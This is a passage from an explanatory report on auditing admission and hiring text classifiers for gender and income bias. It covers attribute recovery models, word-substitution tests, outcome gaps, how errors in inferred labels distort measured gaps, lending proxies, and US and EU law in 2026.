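|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.7 |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

Anonymising helped most when people had more or less stated the fact, and much less when GPT-4 had to infer it from context. Level 4 is an exception because many of its cases depended on looking up a name, such as the name of a local event, and the anonymiser removed names.

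The 7.7-point drop for the hardest cases is weak evidence because it reflects a difference of one correct guess, from 9 out of 13 before anonymising to 8 out of 13 afterwards. Levels 1 to 3 contain many more cases, so they are better evidence that the protection weakens as the clues become less direct.

The experiment can't show whether anonymising hides gender better than income, because it didn't test gender. The anonymiser removed words such as "husband", which presumably made gender harder to infer. Among clues to income, it removed sums of money such as salaries, but it would have left in a complaint about being unable to pay the rent.

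## What should an audit of a text classifier check?

Removing information about gender or income from a classifier usually leaves some behind, so whoever uses the classifier should check its results for real people. Suppose a university scores admission essays with a classifier and wants to know whether results differ between women and men, or between richer and poorer applicants. An auditor needs the essays, the scores and decisions, and the gender and household income that applicants reported. Access to the classifier's internal representation also helps.

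### Recovering gender and income

The auditor starts by training one new model to infer gender from the essays and another to infer income. Their accuracy shows how much information about each was available to the classifier. Training the same kinds of models on the classifier's internal representation shows how much of that information it kept. These models need to be new even if the developers already trained against an adversary, because Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier recovered gender from a network after the network's own adversary had failed to do so. If the university rents a language model and can't access its internal representation, the auditor can only run the test on the essays.

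An auditor should keep all of an applicant's essays on the same side of the train-test split, so that recognising a writer can't raise the model's score. Sikdar, Sachdeva and colleagues (2020) followed this rule with Amazon reviews in *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*. They took each reviewer's gender from the user name. Their network classified 75.2% of single reviews correctly, and accuracy rose to 82.2% when they gave all of a reviewer's texts the label most of them had received. An auditor should therefore test the recovery models on as much text as the classifier reads, which may be four essays rather than one.

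AUC is the best score to report, because it doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. Its margin of error should come from resampling applicants rather than essays, since four essays by one person are not independent. For income, the AUC for the top quarter against the bottom quarter and the correlation with the reported amount are also worth reporting. Mistakes in reported income will lower all of these scores.

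### Reading the words in context

Next, the auditor should rank the words the classifier uses in two ways, by frequency ratio and by contribution to accuracy. To measure a word's contribution, the auditor shuffles its counts among the test essays, so that they no longer match the writers, and records how much the AUC falls. Related words such as "eagle" and "scouting" should be shuffled together, because the model can still use one if only the other is shuffled.

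Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, compared the share of women and of men who used each word among 14,464 American Twitter users. They counted users so that a few people who used a word often couldn't inflate the result. More than 500 terms were significantly associated with each gender, even after a strict correction for testing thousands of terms. A list of the top ten terms leaves out nearly all of these.

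A list of the language typical of a whole group can also be wrong about many of its members. Bamman and colleagues clustered the users by vocabulary, without using gender. Women overall used slightly fewer dictionary words than men (74.2 per 100 words against 74.9), but the cluster with the highest share of women (90%) used 75.6, more than either overall figure. If a classifier rewarded dictionary words, an auditor with only the overall figures would conclude that it favoured men and miss that it also favoured this mostly female cluster.

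Some differences between groups disappear when people write the same kind of text. Bamman and colleagues describe a study of blogs by Herring and Paolillo, in which women more often wrote diaries and men more often wrote posts that linked to other sites. Within each kind of blog, the gender differences in the word classes they studied were no longer significant. Essay prompts could create similar differences, so the auditor should compare essays that answer the same prompt.

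The auditor also has to read some of the sentences. Alvero and colleagues needed footnotes to explain "ets", "eld" and "paulo", and a reader without them might mistake "ets" for the testing company ETS. Bamman and colleagues checked ambiguous words in random tweets and found, for example, that "idol" usually meant the television programme *American Idol*.

### Changing the words and scoring again

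To find out whether a word affects decisions, the auditor replaces it in every essay where it occurs and scores the essays again:

effect of the word = average of (original score − score after the replacement)

An audit should also count how many decisions change, because a tiny change in score can alter the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off. Replacing a word is usually better than deleting it, since a broken sentence may lower the score for reasons unrelated to gender or income. Harmless edits, such as changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday", can also shift a language model's score. If such edits move scores about as much as replacing "softball" does, there is little reason to attribute the change to "softball" in particular.

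The replacement must also remove the clue, which is difficult. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to rewrite short comments from SynthPAI, the collection by imaginary forum users, so that a language model could no longer infer a particular attribute. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and worked 37% of the time, while replacing a specific term with a more general one worked 67%. One participant reworded a comment about an MBA but left in "MBA". A privacy tool changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still inferred that the writer was married.

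An auditor should run the recovery models on the altered essays too. If the models infer income as well as before, an unchanged decision isn't evidence that the classifier doesn't use income.

Intuition is a poor guide to which words to replace. Wang and colleagues also asked participants which attributes a model could infer from each comment. They chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. The word lists are a better starting point, and the auditor should replace related words both one at a time and together. Changing "rent", "bills" and "wage" in the same essay may have a clear effect even if changing any one of them doesn't.

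### Comparing what happens to each group

Comparing outcomes covers every cue at once, including the ones that nobody thought to replace. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, define several gaps that an auditor can measure. For income, three of them are

acceptance gap = P(accepted | richer) − P(accepted | poorer)

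true positive gap = P(accepted | richer and qualified) − P(accepted | poorer and qualified)

true negative gap = P(rejected | richer and unqualified) − P(rejected | poorer and unqualified)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Richer | Poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 400 |
| Qualified and accepted | 400 (80%) | 280 (70%) |
| Unqualified and rejected | 450 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
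| All accepted | 450 (45%) | 340 (34%) |

The acceptance gap is 11 points, partly because there are more qualified applicants in the richer group. The true positive gap of 10 points is more troubling, because it means a qualified applicant has a worse chance if the family is poorer. If the university closed that gap by accepting 80% of the qualified poorer applicants, it would still accept 45% of richer applicants and 38% of poorer ones. As Alvero and colleagues point out, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness, so the university has to decide which gaps matter most.

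Measuring error rates also requires a record of which applicants were qualified. Past admission decisions are a bad choice because they may contain the bias the audit is meant to detect. Graduation is better, but the university only observes it for students it admitted. It is easier to start with the acceptance gap, which doesn't require such a record.

Both comparisons should use the gender and income that applicants reported. They should also cover combinations of the two, such as women from poorer families, because an advantage for richer men can be hard to see in the averages for all men and all richer applicants.

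### When income is hard to recover

An audit should include the income comparison even if the recovery model can barely infer income, because a classifier can combine many cues that each reveal almost nothing.

Suppose there are 100 words that each appear in 11% of poorer applicants' essays and 10% of richer applicants' essays, independently of each other. Each word's ratio is only 1.1, so none would come near the top of a list ranked by ratio. A university's classifier subtracts one point for each of these words in an essay, and the university accepts everyone who loses six points or fewer.

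| | Richer | Poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Average points lost | 10 | 11 |
| Accepted | 11.7% | 6.7% |

Richer applicants are about 1.7 times as likely to get in, yet even the best possible guess of income from these words would be right only 56.5% of the time. The difference between the groups is small on average, but it matters much more when the university accepts only applicants who use unusually few of the words.

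As a rule of thumb, US hiring guidelines treat an acceptance rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Here the poorer group's rate is 57% of the richer group's. The rule doesn't cover income, but the comparison helps show how large the gap is.

Replacing any one of these words would change an essay's score by only one point, so each word would look trivial in a substitution test, and only the comparison of outcomes would reveal the problem.

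### When nobody recorded the groups

Many organisations have no self-reported labels. US lenders, for example, are not allowed to collect race for credit cards or car loans, as Kallus and colleagues explain. An auditor may instead infer each writer's group and compare the inferred groups, but wrong labels change the measured gap between them.

Suppose the two groups are the same size and each label is right with probability *a*, whatever the person's group and whatever the decision. Let *m* and *w* be the true acceptance rates of men and women. The people labelled as men are a mixture, with an acceptance rate of *am* + (1 − *a*)*w*. For the people labelled as women it is *aw* + (1 − *a*)*m*. Subtracting one from the other gives

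measured gap = (2*a* − 1) × true gap

The same formula works for income. At the neural network's accuracies in the essay study, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 3.3 points for income (*a* = 66.7%) and 5.5 points for gender (*a* = 77.5%). At 50% accuracy, no gap would appear. Inferred labels would therefore make unfairness by income look smaller than equal unfairness by gender.

Dividing the measured gap by 2*a* − 1 recovers the true gap but also increases chance variation. For income, the auditor would need about nine times as many applicants to get the same precision as with correct labels. If the groups differ in size, the right divisor is instead the share of "woman" labels that are correct, plus the share of "man" labels that are correct, minus 1.

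### Errors that follow the decision

The formula fails if the labelling errors are related to the decisions, and they probably will be when the labels and decisions are based on the same words. Suppose a gender model correctly labels 77.5% of women and 77.5% of men. An employer's classifier accepts 40% of the applicants the model labels as men and 20% of those it labels as women, regardless of their actual gender.

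Men's true acceptance rate is then 35.5% (0.775 × 40 + 0.225 × 20) and women's is 24.5%, a gap of 11 points. An audit with inferred labels would report a gap of 20 points. Applying the correction would move the estimate further from the true gap, to 36 points (20 / 0.55).

Real labelling errors follow patterns. Bamman and colleagues trained a classifier that identified gender correctly 88.0% of the time, then looked closely at people whose language was atypical. On average, 58% of the women's regular Twitter contacts were women. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose writing the classifier scored as most typical of women, and 40% for the least typical tenth. Among men, the share of male contacts ranged from 78% for the most typical to 49% for the least typical.

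The vocabulary clusters show the same pattern. The mostly male clusters, on subjects such as sport, politics and technology, included 1,052 women, and the mostly female clusters included 1,242 men. Bamman and colleagues inferred gender from first names, so a few of these people may have been mislabeled, but the pattern is too regular to be noise.

Inferring gender from text could easily distort an audit of hiring. A woman who works in software may use much the same technical vocabulary as her male colleagues. If that vocabulary leads a gender model to label her a man and a screening classifier to give her a high score, the audit counts her success as a man's, which lowers the apparent success rate of women.

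An audit should check whether the words used to infer gender could also affect the outcome being compared. In a study of Amazon reviews, Sikdar and colleagues inferred gender from the review text when the user name gave no clue. They kept the cases where the model's confidence was at least 70% and compared how helpful other customers found those same reviews. Words such as "solid" and "drive" pointed to men. If shoppers for computers like reviews with those words, the reviews labelled as men's will be rated more helpful whoever wrote them. The comparison suits a study of "performed" gender, meaning how masculine or feminine the writing is, but it would be a poor way to find out how shoppers treat women.

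### Lessons from lending

Researchers have studied these errors most closely in lending, where auditors often infer race from surnames and addresses. Chen, Kallus and colleagues give an example in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one.

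The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group measures a gap of 100 points. These labels are right for 70% of people, so the formula for unrelated errors would give a gap of only 16 points.

In a second example, the bank approves group B more often than group A within each neighbourhood, but still favours the richer neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, and the measured gap is 46 points.

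Chen and colleagues propose using probabilities instead of firm labels. Each person in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points in the first example, because people in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval whatever their group. In the second, it gives 18.4, which is closer than the 46 from firm labels but still too high. The method is reliable only if group makes no difference to the decision among people with the same proxy value. With real mortgage data, firm labels generally overstated the gap and probabilities tended to understate it.

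Errors can also vary with wealth. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared inferred labels with the race North Carolina voters had reported. The standard method, which combines surnames with local population figures, mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and more than 65% in the richest. People in richer areas are presumably more likely to get a loan, so a loan audit that used these labels would mislabel many successful Black applicants, usually as white.

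A language model given full names and counties did better. Dasanaike reports no such pattern for Black voters with Gemini, but the test was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), so a weaker pattern may exist. For Hispanic voters, both methods' errors increased with local income. Higher accuracy helps, but the remaining errors may still be harmful.

Kallus and colleagues prove that inferred labels generally can't determine the true gap, only a range of possible gaps, however many people the data include. They combine a dataset that records decisions but not groups with another that records groups but not decisions, and find every gap that fits both.

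Suppose an auditor compares acceptance rates for equal numbers of men and women, using gender labels that are 77.5% accurate for each group. The rates are 32.75% for people labelled men and 27.25% for people labelled women. If labelling errors were unrelated to decisions, the true gap would be 10 points in men's favour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 50.5 points in men's favour to 39.5 points in women's, depending on which mislabelled people were accepted. Men would be ahead by 50.5 points if everyone accepted among those labelled men were a man, along with as many as possible of those accepted among people labelled women. Women would be ahead by 39.5 points if as many of the accepted people as possible were women.

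If the labels were 98% accurate and the true rates stayed the same, the range would be 5.6 to 13.6 points in men's favour, which is narrow enough to be useful. But GPT-4 came close to that accuracy for sex only on Reddit profiles that human readers could label, and nothing comes close for household income.

It is usually better to ask a random sample of applicants their gender. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men who reported their own gender, the margin of error on a gap of 10 points would be about 4 points. Some applicants will refuse, which can bias the sample, but the university can at least count them. The same survey could ask about household income, preferably with a parent helping the applicant answer.

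### Should anyone build these detectors?

Models that infer gender and income from text are useful to an auditor, but someone could also use them to profile people. Alvero and colleagues argue for building them. They think any university that reads essays by computer should assume from the start that the essays reveal who wrote them, and they hope that seeing the patterns will make human readers more careful. They cite hiring research in which evaluators favoured applicants with familiar interests, and a medical school's admissions program, described in 1988, that had learned from biased data to prefer white men. An admissions officer who rowed at university may not notice that they favour rowers until someone shows that rowing is much more common in richer applicants' essays.

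They also warn that the same tools could pick out groups for discrimination or preference. A university short of money could look for applicants who seem able to pay full fees. Even a well-meant use could mislead readers if about a third of the labels are wrong, because seeing "probably low income" beside an essay may affect the reading more than the essay does.

The argument for not building a detector is weaker now that anyone can ask a large language model to guess a writer's gender or income. A detector trained on a university's own applicants is still more dangerous in one respect, because it would be available where admissions decisions are made. People disagree about how much such inferences matter. After Wang and colleagues told participants what a model could infer from the comments, 44% were at least slightly concerned in all four cases they saw, and 28% weren't concerned in any.

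Building a detector for an audit seems justified if the auditors keep it away from the people who make decisions, publish only results for groups, and delete the guesses about individuals afterwards. But the most important check, using self-reported labels to compare outcomes between groups, doesn't need a detector. A university that has those labels but only builds a detector takes more risk and learns less than it would by comparing outcomes.

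### The law in late 2026

Anti-discrimination law protects sex far more widely than income. Chen and colleagues list the groups protected by the two main US fair-lending laws. Both laws protect sex but neither protects income, which makes sense because lenders need to know whether a borrower can repay. The nearest equivalent is in one of the laws, which protects people who receive public assistance. An employer or university that disadvantages poorer people because of the words they use may therefore break no discrimination law, unless the effect also falls on a protected group.

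US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which roughly means treating someone differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more. A classifier that lowers a score for the word "softball" without being given the person's gender is mainly a matter of disparate impact. The federal government retreated from enforcing disparate impact in 2026. The Transportation Department moved to drop its rule in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims by August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

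The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from its main fair-lending regulation. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on 29 October to reverse the change, according to a press release from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

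In employment, the ban on disparate impact is part of the Civil Rights Act itself, so an agency can't repeal it. Burrows argues that it still covers AI hiring tools in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC has since decided to stop enforcing that part of the law, according to a protest letter from Representative Scott, a Democrat. The Justice Department has also argued that hiring procedures are presumptively job-related, which would make them harder to challenge. Former EEOC leaders reply that this conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

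The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC plans to rescind. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to finalize the rescission in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Employers could still use the four-fifths calculation, but they would lose the EEOC's long-standing guidance on how to show that a test is fair.

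Labels may become scarcer too. In July the EEOC voted to publish a proposal to end employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. The law firm Seyfarth calls these reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of such information. They can't replace self-reported labels in an audit because they count employees, not applicants. But they let outsiders check whether a company's results look unusual.

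In the European Union, an auditor should first check whether they may use the data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender and income are not among them, so an auditor can use both under the ordinary rules, which still require a legal basis and a limited purpose.

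The essays may be more sensitive than the labels, because words such as "latina" and "jewish" can reveal ethnicity or religion. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That exception matters for an audit by ethnicity, but not for a comparison of acceptance rates by reported gender or income.
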